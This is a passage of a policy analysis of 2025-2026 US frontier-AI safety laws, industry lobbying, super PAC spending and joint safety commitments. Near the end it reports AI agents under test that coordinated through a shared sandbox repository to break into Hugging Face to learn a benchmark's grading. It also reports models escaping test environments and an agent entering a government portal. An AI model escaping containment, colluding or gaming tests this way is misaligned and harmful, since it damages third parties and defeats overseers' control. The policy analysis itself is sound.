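SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The law requires developers to report serious safety incidents and protects employees who raise concerns. Before passing it, legislators cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, which is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company that has to publish a plan. They also let companies summarize the risks from models used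 only internally in confidential reports to the state, instead of publishing the summaries.

Anthropic was the only leading developer to endorse the bill, according to *Anthropic pushes states to compete on ever-tougher AI safety rules* (2026), in the newsletter Shopifreaks. OpenAI had asked Newsom to let companies comply by following federal or European commitments instead. The business groups Silicon Valley Leadership Group and Chamber of Progress opposed the bill. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, a year to the day after his veto.

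Anthropic was already publishing a safety policy and reports on its models when it endorsed SB 53. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Backs SB 53*, the company argued that the law would stop rivals from dropping their safeguards to gain an edge. The endorsement resembles a strategy of raising rivals' costs, except that SB 53 exempts small companies from its main requirements, so any advantage to Anthropic would have come at the expense of large rivals that were doing less about safety. A company that only wanted to keep its existing safeguards without falling behind would also have endorsed the bill, so Anthropic's motive cannot be inferred from the endorsement.

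New York's legislature had passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. It was stricter than SB 53 and would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Kiowa County Press describes critical harm as more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. Even Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thought that version was too broad.

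Governor Kathy Hochul had until the end of the year to decide whether to sign the Act. OpenAI pressed her to match California's law but not exceed it, according to Terms.Law (2026). She signed the Act in December after legislators agreed to amend it. The amendments removed the ban on risky releases and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) says that an audit requirement was also dropped during months of negotiations that the industry heavily influenced.

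New York kept a few terms stricter than California's. The Act creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services and requires developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

### A liability shield and an audit law in Illinois

In 2026 OpenAI backed an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that Anthropic opposed. The bill would have protected developers from liability for catastrophes that their models helped to cause, if the developers had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. The two companies took the same side on another Illinois bill that year.

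SB 3444 reverses the usual situation, because part of the industry wanted a new law and needed a majority to pass it. Anthropic's opposition let legislators reject the liability shield without appearing hostile to AI companies in general. They might have rejected it anyway, since few politicians want to defend a law that limits compensation after a disaster.

Illinois enacted SB 315 instead. It resembles the California and New York laws but adds an annual independent audit, starting in 2028, for developers with more than $500 million in revenue. The auditor checks whether a company has followed its own safety plan, so a company with a weak plan can pass. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

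Both companies took part in negotiating SB 315 and supported it, but TechNet did not. Its representative told a committee in May that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards to guide them, Springfield Business Journal reported. The House passed the bill unanimously, and only five senators voted against it, according to the Daily Herald. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026.

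The companies that would have to pay for the audits had accepted them, which made the associations' warnings less persuasive. Similarly, legislators in 2009 could point out that Philip Morris wanted the tobacco bill. But OpenAI and Anthropic had also helped write SB 315, so their support is partly a sign that they found its terms easy to meet.

### Evaluations every four months in Massachusetts

Anthropic and OpenAI split again over a Massachusetts proposal. The first version, in Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3178*, was close to California's law. On 23 July 2026 a senator proposed an amendment, Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3224* (2026), with three further duties for large frontier developers:

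- **Risk reports.** Every 180 days, a company must publish its own assessment of the catastrophic risks from its models, in enough detail for a reasonable person to follow its reasoning.
- **Audits.** Every year, a third party must check whether the company has complied with the law and its own safety plan.
- **Evaluations.** At least every 120 days, a third party must assess the risks for itself, with access to the company's most capable models and unredacted documents. It must publish its findings, including any disagreement with the company's risk report.

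The evaluations go furthest beyond Illinois's law because the evaluator judges how dangerous the models are, as well as whether the company has kept its promises. But the state could not use the findings to stop a company from developing AI, according to *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026).

Anthropic called the Massachusetts proposal the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reported that OpenAI and Google opposed it. OpenAI's head of state policy, Donnie Fowler, likened the Illinois audit to an annual car inspection and the Massachusetts evaluations to taking the engine apart. OpenAI said the reviews would delay models that help defend against cyberattacks. The amendment does not require a company to wait for an evaluation before releasing a model, so any delay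 would come from the extra work or the company's own caution.

The Massachusetts Senate approved the AI rules on 24 July as part of a $575 million economic development bill. Governor Maura Healey had not included them in her original proposal, and the House still had to agree. In August OpenAI wrote to the committee of legislators negotiating the final text and asked it to copy Illinois. The committee was still negotiating in mid-November, and NEPM's *Pre-holiday crunch* (2026) gives its deadline as 5 January 2027.

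### Other state bills

OpenAI and Anthropic also backed two California bills on outside assessment of AI systems. SB 813 proposed that the state approve private organisations to assess AI systems, and AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors. This support is weak evidence of how developers respond to safety regulation, because the bills concern assessors and auditors more than developers.

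In Connecticut, a trade association, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), opposed SB 5, a broad AI bill, at a hearing in March 2026 and asked Governor Ned Lamont in May to veto it. He signed it anyway, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts. Two years earlier, he had helped stop another broad AI bill by threatening a veto.

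Bills also failed or were narrowed for reasons that had little to do with whether companies agreed. Utah's HB 286 would have made large developers publish safety plans and report incidents. It cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable" in a letter to the Senate majority leader, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

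Colorado passed a law in 2024 that required companies to guard against discrimination by AI systems, and then postponed it twice. In April 2026 xAI sued to block the law, and the US Justice Department joined the case. Three weeks later the governor signed a much weaker replacement. The blog post *Fifty Legislatures, One Machine* (lockestep1776, 2026) treats this as a surrender to the litigation, but legislators had been arguing over the law since it passed, so the lawsuit may only have hastened the change. Still, xAI could sue without the rest of the industry, just as individual cigarette companies could challenge the FDA's picture warnings.

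### Did division help the bills pass?

The table shows the main positions on the bills that would have changed what frontier developers owe the public, along with Connecticut's broader law.

| Bill | Main content | In favour | Against or seeking changes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Safety plans, audits, liability | Musk; Anthropic, with reservations | OpenAI, Google, Meta | Vetoed September 2024 |
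| California SB 53 | Published safety plans, incident reports | Anthropic | Business groups; OpenAI sought other ways to comply | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Safety plans, incident reports; at first also a ban on risky releases | Anthropic, eventually | OpenAI wanted it to match California's law | Signed December 2025 with amendments; takes effect January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Protection from liability | OpenAI | Anthropic | Not enacted |
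| Illinois SB 315 | Disclosure and annual audits | OpenAI, Anthropic | TechNet | Signed July 2026; audits from 2028 |
| Massachusetts proposal | Disclosure, audits, evaluations every 120 days | Anthropic | OpenAI, Google | In negotiation, November 2026 |
| Connecticut SB 5 | Broad AI law | | CCIA | Signed 2026 |

Safety bills did not consistently fare better when AI developers disagreed about them. Anthropic and OpenAI took different positions on both SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, and SB 53, which he signed. Both companies supported SB 315, the bill that passed most easily. The disagreement over SB 315 was between the frontier developers and an association that represents a wider range of technology companies.

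None of these bills was openly opposed by every leading developer, so there is no case of united opposition to compare with the divided ones. The original RAISE Act came closest to united opposition, because even a co-founder of Anthropic had criticised it, and it lost its strictest provisions before Hochul signed it. That fits the idea that a more united industry is better at weakening a rule, but Hochul may have wanted a law like California's regardless of what the companies thought.

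A handful of well-known bills is also a poor sample of state AI legislation. CCIA counted 1,134 AI bills introduced in the states in 2025, of which 131 (about 12 percent) became law. Many bills fail before any company has to take a public position.

### Weaker bills and willing governors

The content of the bills explains the results better than division among developers does. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the strictest state proposals failed, while more modest ones that matched companies' existing practices became law. The best comparison is between California's SB 1047 and SB 53, which had the same author and reached the same governor a year apart. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and signed SB 53, which required less.

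Anthropic's position also changed between those bills, from hesitant approval to full endorsement. The endorsement could have made it easier for Newsom to sign the second, but it may have added little, because Anthropic was responding to the same changes in content as he was.

Removing the ban on risky releases from New York's bill made it more likely to become law, but was also a success for the companies that wanted looser rules. Illinois was an exception to the pattern because its audit requirement made its law stricter than earlier laws, though legislators limited the burden by postponing the audits to 2028.

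Governors' own preferences mattered most once the legislature had voted. Newsom wanted a different approach from SB 1047's, and Hochul insisted on amendments before she would sign. Pritzker said states had a responsibility to act because the federal government was unwilling to, StateScoop reported. Lamont's change of mind is harder to attribute to preference alone, because he was governor in both 2024 and 2026. Differences in the bills and the political climate could both have affected him.

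Public opinion probably helped these laws pass, but the best figure comes too late to explain most of them. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports an exit poll after the November 2026 elections in which 56 percent of voters said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Illinois, New York and California had already acted by then. The question also combined AI with data centres, so a voter angry about electricity bills may have had no opinion on safety audits.

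Massachusetts is the only case where a frightening event came just before a vote. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the state Senate approved the evaluations later that month. Anthropic was already supporting a strict Massachusetts proposal by mid-July, so the attack probably did not inspire the idea, though it may have increased support for it in the vote.

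### How earlier laws changed the companies' positions

Earlier laws made later ones easier to pass and cheaper to obey. Illinois modelled SB 315 largely on the California and New York laws, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), and the first Massachusetts text used California's thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue. Suppose a company spends $5 million preparing a safety plan and a reporting system for California. If New York requires exactly the same things, the company may only need to send its documents to another office. It then has little reason to fight New York's law, and some reason to support it if the alternative is a law with different requirements.

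With Congress deadlocked, OpenAI's strategy was to have large states "mirror each other" and so create a national standard, its chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, told POLITICO (*The next phase of OpenAI's political strategy*). Stan (2026) reports in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue* that OpenAI's president was meanwhile helping to fund a super PAC (a political committee that can spend without limit on elections) that wanted federal law to override state AI laws.

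Anthropic wanted each state to go further than the last. Even a small difference between two mostly identical laws can raise the standard developers have to meet. A developer that has to report an incident to New York within 72 hours gains almost nothing from California's 15-day deadline, because it will already have written the report.

As a result, OpenAI changed which rules it asked other states to adopt. It had not endorsed SB 53 in 2025, but it later asked New York to copy the law. In 2026 it supported Illinois's audit requirement, and a few weeks after the requirement became law, it asked Massachusetts to copy it. Each time, OpenAI defended an existing law against a stricter proposal. This suggests that OpenAI supported these rules partly because it expected to face them anyway, as Drahos found with oil companies and methane.

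If that is right, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on SB 315 partly because of the laws that came before it, and they split in Massachusetts because the proposal there was the first to go well beyond those laws. The evaluations would be a better test than SB 53 of whether one large developer's support can get a strict rule passed over its rivals' objections. But the result will be hard to interpret, because Massachusetts legislators have to accept or reject the AI rules together with hundreds of unrelated provisions on subjects such as housing and liquor licences.

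## AI developers, federal law and the 2026 elections

While AI developers argued over individual state bills, much of the technology industry was asking Congress to preempt them all. An industry that opposes a new rule normally has the advantage of defending existing policy, but by 2026 the existing policy was a growing set of state laws. Companies that wanted to override those laws needed majorities in both chambers and the president's signature, while their opponents only had to block the legislation.

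### Attempts to override the states without a federal standard

In 2025 Republicans in Congress put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a budget bill. It would have blocked state regulation and created no federal rules to replace it. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

President Trump then tried to limit state laws without Congress. Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, told the attorney general to set up a task force whose only job was to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also cut off states with "onerous" AI laws from part of a federal broadband fund. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which a federal regulatory scheme would override a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflicted. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, objected that neither a president nor an agency can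 cancel state laws on its own authority (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). No court had ruled on the question when Colorado weakened its law.

The trade association CCIA makes an economic case for a single standard. Its chief economist estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue he expects from faster AI adoption, so the figure depends almost entirely on his assumptions, as Broadband Breakfast points out. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, also argues that inconsistent state rules are hardest on small businesses. That may be true of privacy or age-verification laws, but it is a weak argument against the state laws on frontier models,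 which place their main duties on large companies.

### The FRONTIER Act

Two House members, the California Republican Jay Obernolte and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, made a more serious proposal. In June 2026 they released a draft that combined federal rules with a three-year freeze on state laws (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Within two weeks, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states had signed a letter against the freeze. One of them, the Utah Republican Doug Fiefia, was still arguing in December that "three years is a lifetime in AI."

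Obernolte and Trahan narrowed the preemption and introduced the frontier parts of the draft on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act, with three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) shows that its requirements increase with the size of the company:

- **Every frontier developer** must publish a report on the risks of each new model and tell the Commerce Department about serious safety incidents. As in California, the law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations.
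- **Large developers** must also publish a safety plan, follow it and pay for an annual audit of whether they do. These are companies with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years.
- **Very large developers** must also hire an evaluator to judge, on a continuing basis, whether their safeguards are good enough. The limits here are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending.

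The last requirement resembles the evaluations Massachusetts was considering the same week. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day, so a violation that lasted a month could cost $30 million. California's maximum is $1 million in total.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require the evaluators to hold a licence and to show that they were independent of the AI industry. They could lose the licence if a model they had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless they showed that they had found the problem and recommended a fix that the developer ignored. Lenient evaluators would therefore risk losing their licence, whereas the auditors of Responsible Care had nothing to lose by being lenient.

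If an evaluator found an imminent risk of catastrophe, it would have 72 hours to tell the secretary of commerce, who could suspend the model. In an emergency, the secretary could suspend it without warning for up to 45 days. A longer order would need written findings and would expire after 90 days unless the secretary made new ones. The developer could demand a hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order. After that, the developer could go to court.

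In return, states could not impose "new substantive obligations" on developers covering disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits and evaluations, or incident reporting. In a summary, Trahan named the California, New York and Illinois laws as the targets. States would keep their general laws, their protections for children and their rules for people who use AI.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a research group, called the July bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", though he wanted some flaws fixed, according to Capitol Releases. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project had said the June draft replaced "a state floor with a federal ceiling", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Her phrase also describes the trade-off in the July bill, which was stricter than any state law in force but would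 have made states wait for Congress if they wanted to go further in those three areas.

### Anthropic's leaked draft

On 9 September 2026 OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, Reuters reported. Anthropic had sought a federal law for longer and was by then circulating its own draft among a few congressional offices. Politico published the draft on 16 October.

The draft included provisions Anthropic's allies would have expected, such as published safety plans, protection for whistleblowers and regular outside evaluations. The dispute was over what would happen if an evaluator found something alarming. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* reports that the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of killing or severely injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more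 than $1 billion in damage. The danger would also have to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control.

That threshold was close to the FRONTIER Act's, and both followed California law. The two proposals differed more in who would decide whether to stop a model. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would first have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, D.C. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluator, and would have to weigh the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public.

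| | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Anthropic's draft, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can stop a model | The commerce secretary, with court review afterwards | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
| Evaluators | Need a government licence | Register with the department and certify themselves |
| Standards for evaluators | The department writes and updates them | The department has no power to write them |
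| State laws | No new duties on disclosure, audits or incident reporting | Much the same, and states could not suspend a model over catastrophic risk |

### The critics and Anthropic's reply

Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, argued that the draft would leave the public less protected than under existing law. State courts have general powers to order a company to stop doing something dangerous. The draft appeared to remove those powers for catastrophic AI risks and give the federal government a weaker version of them. Calvin also noted that the draft required the judge to consider the harm from blocking a model, but not the harm from leaving it running.

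Bullock worried about the evaluators because developers would choose and pay them. Without licensing, he expected evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. He was otherwise the mildest of the critics, calling the draft "pretty reasonable" and saying he thought it improved on the FRONTIER Act by giving auditors better access to information. He also suggested an honest reason for limiting the government's emergency powers: a president who disliked a particular company could abuse them.

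Other critics thought Anthropic was protecting itself. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* that the company feared enforcement against itself more than it feared a government too weak to enforce rules on everyone. The draft doesn't show which motive Anthropic had, because a company with either could have written it. Critics had a stronger argument based on Anthropic's own policy framework from June, in which the company opposed preemption unless the federal law matched or exceeded the framework's strongest measures. They argued that the draft fell short of those measures.

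Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied a few days later. Mowshowitz quotes him at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said that:

- **On preemption**, Anthropic had held since 2024 that Congress should override state safety laws only with a very strong federal standard. The company would revise the draft to make clear that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model.
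- **On blocking a model**, the power needed protection against abuse, but the bar should not be so high that nobody could ever use it. He compared the procedure with those for urgent workplace and chemical hazards.
- **On the threshold**, the numbers came from California law, and it was probably time to reconsider them.
- **On the summer's incidents**, Anthropic had added a power to halt a developer's internal use of a model, and a duty to report when a model broke out of containment and reached outside systems.

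Mowshowitz accepted that the power over internal use was a big improvement. He rejected the comparison with workplace safety because a mistake with a frontier model might be impossible to undo. He pointed out that workplace regulators can get a temporary court order without notifying the employer first. He thought the government should stop the model before arguing about it.

### Where the developers agreed

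The draft brought Anthropic closer to its rivals on who should write the rules. In July Anthropic had praised the Massachusetts evaluations, which its draft would probably have overridden. By October both Anthropic and OpenAI accepted compulsory federal rules and were willing to give up at least some state rules in exchange.

They were still far from acting together. Anthropic wrote its draft alone.

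Anthropic's usual allies in the safety movement attacked its leaked AI safety bill within hours, and by 20 October the company had promised changes (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). If Anthropic had joined a common industry position on preemption, it would have lost supporters it had spent years winning.

### Two networks of super PACs

Meanwhile, the companies' executives and investors were funding opposite sides in the November 2026 congressional elections. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs launched in August 2025, wanted light federal regulation that would override state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna were also among its largest donors.

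Public First, founded a few months later to oppose it, wanted stricter rules. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself gave millions to a nonprofit linked to the network, on condition that the nonprofit not spend the money on elections.

Published totals differ because they count different things:

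| Source | Amount | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| NDTV Profit | At least $54 million for Leading the Future, over $63 million for Public First | Spending on the midterms as a whole; Public First supplied its own figure |
| Tech Influence Watch, the writer Molly White's tracker | $79 million | AI super PACs' spending on 68 House and Senate seats |
| Sledge | $50.7 million | Both networks, primaries only, from federal election records |

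NDTV Profit's two figures add up to about $117 million, $38 million more than the tracker's total. State races explain a little of the gap, since Leading the Future spent over $2 million on the Florida governor's race. Public First may also have counted costs that a tracker of congressional races leaves out. By either count, the side that wanted more regulation had enough money to compete, which opponents of industry lobbies rarely have.

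### New York and South Carolina

The networks spent the most on the June primary in New York's 12th congressional district, where the Democratic nominee was almost certain to win in November. Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, was a candidate. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge's count from election records is slightly lower, at $21.3 million for both sides combined, or about two-fifths of the networks' primary spending.

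Bores lost. Leading the Future had shown that writing an AI law could bring millions of dollars in hostile advertising, although the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. The victory also had drawbacks. It mobilised safety advocates, and Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million after strong objections from OpenAI's employees. Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor the network had named, announced in October that he would not give again. Meta took back $25 million of the $65 million it had put into its own political spending.

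After the primaries, the networks mostly avoided close races. Sledge found in late October that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections. The largest exception was South Carolina, where groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million (just over $4.1 million, according to NDTV Profit) on Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won in a state that usually elects Republicans by wide margins.

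### What the win rates are worth

Leading the Future backed 48 candidates for Congress and 41 (85 percent) won, with two races still uncalled when NDTV Profit published the figures. Public First backed 17 and 10 (59 percent) won. Both networks claimed success, and Public First's co-founder, Brad Carson, called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts".

Leading the Future's rate is higher mainly because it supported so many candidates in safe seats. A network that backed 40 certain winners and lost seven of eight close races would also finish with 41 out of 48. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that the AI and cryptocurrency super PACs won every safe race, but that most of their money in competitive races went to losing candidates.

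Candidates who won with Leading the Future's support also did not always side with it. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of its main beneficiaries, called for "federal guardrails", and Byron Donalds, whom it helped to become governor of Florida, came out in favour of state AI rules. Public First's winners were closer to its aims. They included Scott Wiener, who wrote California's two frontier AI bills, and Manny Rutinel, an author of Colorado's law.

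### The comparison with cryptocurrency

The cryptocurrency industry ran a more united campaign. One network, Fairshake, accounted for about $154.5 million of the roughly $170 million that White attributes to the industry, though NDTV Profit puts Fairshake's total at $166 million. Fairshake reported backing winners in 86 of 93 races. By White's count, its candidates won all 74 races in which they were favoured and 10 of the 18 competitive ones, and about half of its money went to losing candidates. The industry spent $64 million in Ohio trying to keep the Democrat Sherrod Brown out of the Senate, but he won.

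Crypto groups did better in primaries, where $30.8 million of the $48.5 million they spent on competitive contests backed winners. In competitive general elections, three of the four candidates Fairshake backed lost, and all three were Republicans. A national swing to the Democrats would produce this pattern, because it would hurt Republicans in general elections but not affect primaries.

### Division, public hostility and the Democratic swing

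The swing explains the election results best. Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. Stan cites a Fortune tally of the closest races, in which most Republicans lost whether Leading the Future or Public First had backed them. If the industry's division had decided those races, Public First's Republicans should have done noticeably better than Leading the Future's. Fairshake's losses also suggest that division wasn't decisive, since its industry was far less divided.

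Public hostility to AI was probably part of the reason for the swing, though its effect is hard to separate from everything else that moved voters that year. In the NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Voters also approved about 40 local measures to restrict data centres. This hostility made the super PACs' support a liability in close races, which changed what they did, and it made politicians less afraid of them. Alex Jacquez of the progressive group Groundwork Collective predicted that members of Congress would now fear voters on this issue more than pro-AI money.

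The industry's division had a smaller effect. It gave candidates like Wiener a rich ally and made it harder for Leading the Future to claim that it spoke for AI companies. Bores still lost, although his side had almost twice as much money. The loss of donors weakened Leading the Future, but a lack of money did not cause its defeats, since the network still had just over $20 million when the campaign ended.

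The moratorium got only one vote in the Senate in July 2025, before either network existed and before the incidents of summer 2026. That is also evidence against attributing too much to division within the industry.

### Floor preemption and the new Congress

On 19 November, 16 days after the election, Trahan published a new summary of the FRONTIER Act. The new version replaced the old clause with floor preemption, under which federal law overrides weaker state rules but leaves stricter ones in force. For example, if Massachusetts adopts evaluations every 120 days and the federal law requires less, developers would have to meet the Massachusetts standard. According to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, the new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors. Trahan had not released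 the full text by the end of the month.

A federal floor gives companies much less of what they wanted, because stricter states could still differ from one another. It could also cause disputes over which law is stricter. A 72-hour reporting deadline is plainly stricter than a 15-day one, but a state might require more frequent audits than the federal law while covering fewer kinds of incident. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center wants Congress to adopt the strongest protections that states have already passed, which would avoid some of these problems. Schruers still wants one harmonised standard.

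Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by 1 December. Trahan may go ahead without him, but she would risk losing Republican votes that the bill needs. In the Senate, the 56 Democrats would need four Republican votes to reach 60, and Trump could still veto the bill. More than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which may help.

If Congress does nothing, the state laws stay in force and states can add to them. Democrats will hold 30 governorships after gaining six in November, and Fiefia plans to reintroduce his bill in Utah. The companies that wanted preemption therefore have more reason to compromise than they did in 2025, when they could still hope for a moratorium without accepting any requirements in exchange.

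## Joint safety commitments among AI developers

While legislators argued over binding rules, AI developers made safety promises, some to each other and some to governments. Nuclear operators governed themselves fairly well because their institute inspected every plant and a regulator could shut a plant down. As of December 2026, AI developers had no joint body with inspectors, although three of them were planning one that might assess models.

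### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. In March 2025 all the members signed an agreement to share information about AI risks, after their experts and lawyers had spent about a year working out what it should cover, according to Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing* lists three kinds of information:

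- **Vulnerabilities**, such as jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards.
- **Threats**, such as likely attackers and the methods they use.
- **Capabilities of concern**, meaning abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to develop biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks.

AI developers have good reason to share some safety information. A jailbreak that works on one model may work on others, and warning a competitor about it gives away little of commercial value. A company could still free-ride by using others' warnings while keeping its own problems secret.

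The Frontier Model Forum can do little if a member stays silent, because its information-sharing agreement is voluntary and it has no power to inspect members' systems or fine them. In a May 2026 issue brief, the forum distinguished information sharing from incident reporting, which involves a formal notification.

### The European code of practice

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is also voluntary, but it describes one way to meet legal duties. The EU's AI Act has placed these duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to the most capable models, whose developers must write a safety plan, assess a model's risks before releasing it and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office.

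OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral were among those that signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI in 2025. Meta refused, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. xAI signed only the safety chapter and complained that other parts of the code would harm innovation.

Meta still had to obey the Act after refusing to sign the code. A company that signs can use its adherence to the code to show that it complies with the Act, while one that refuses has to show this some other way and can expect more questions from the AI Office. A regulator provides this selective incentive, so the companies don't have to discipline one another.

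On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations of a model, restrict the model's sale, and fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's cases under its other recent technology laws have usually taken more than a year, so the first four months were too short to show how firmly it would use these powers.

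### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing an unreleased model on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks. It ran the AI agents in sandboxes, computing environments meant to be sealed off from the outside world, but the sandboxes shared a software repository. According to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, the agents used the repository to communicate and then worked together to break into Hugging Face, where they expected to find answers to the tasks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated and found that about 700 agents had taken part. It thought they had mainly wanted to learn how the grading system worked.

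The attack did little economic damage, but it was one of several failures. Google, Anthropic and Meta also confirmed that models had escaped from test environments, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). In September Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government portal for health statistics in June.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued on 12 September that every frontier developer should act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He also thought that AI systems were speeding up the development of their successors faster than companies could learn to control them. The industry should therefore improve its models more slowly, he wrote, without halting training altogether.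 He proposed three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each company gives outside evaluators lasting access to its systems, much like an employee's. They check whether it keeps its safety promises, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Anthropic committed itself to this step immediately.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from their governments.
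3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed and promised that his company would also accept embedded evaluators. Musk and Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis endorsed the essay too. But Musk expected companies to continue research at the same speed while holding new capabilities back from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. That would be a much smaller concession than Amodei wanted.

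Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, disagreed, arguing that developers already had strong incentives to move at a safe pace without coordinating. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, took a similar view and said that a company should not release a product unless it is confident the product is safe. This is reasonable advice about products, since customers can punish a company that sells a dangerous one, but it does not address harm from testing. The OpenAI model that attacked Hugging Face did so during a test, before OpenAI had released it, and the victim was not a customer.

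### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Anthropic had begun to keep its promise by 15 October, when it announced that six METR employees had company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. They could not see customer data, legally privileged documents or the details of how Anthropic's models were built.

The most contested question was what evaluators could publish. Reuters had reported days earlier that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over publication because they feared trade secrets would leak. Under the terms Anthropic announced, it cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what was removed. Evaluators with less access have fewer rights. SecureBio, a nonprofit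 reviewing the biological and chemical weapons chapter of an Anthropic risk report, needs the company's approval to publish.

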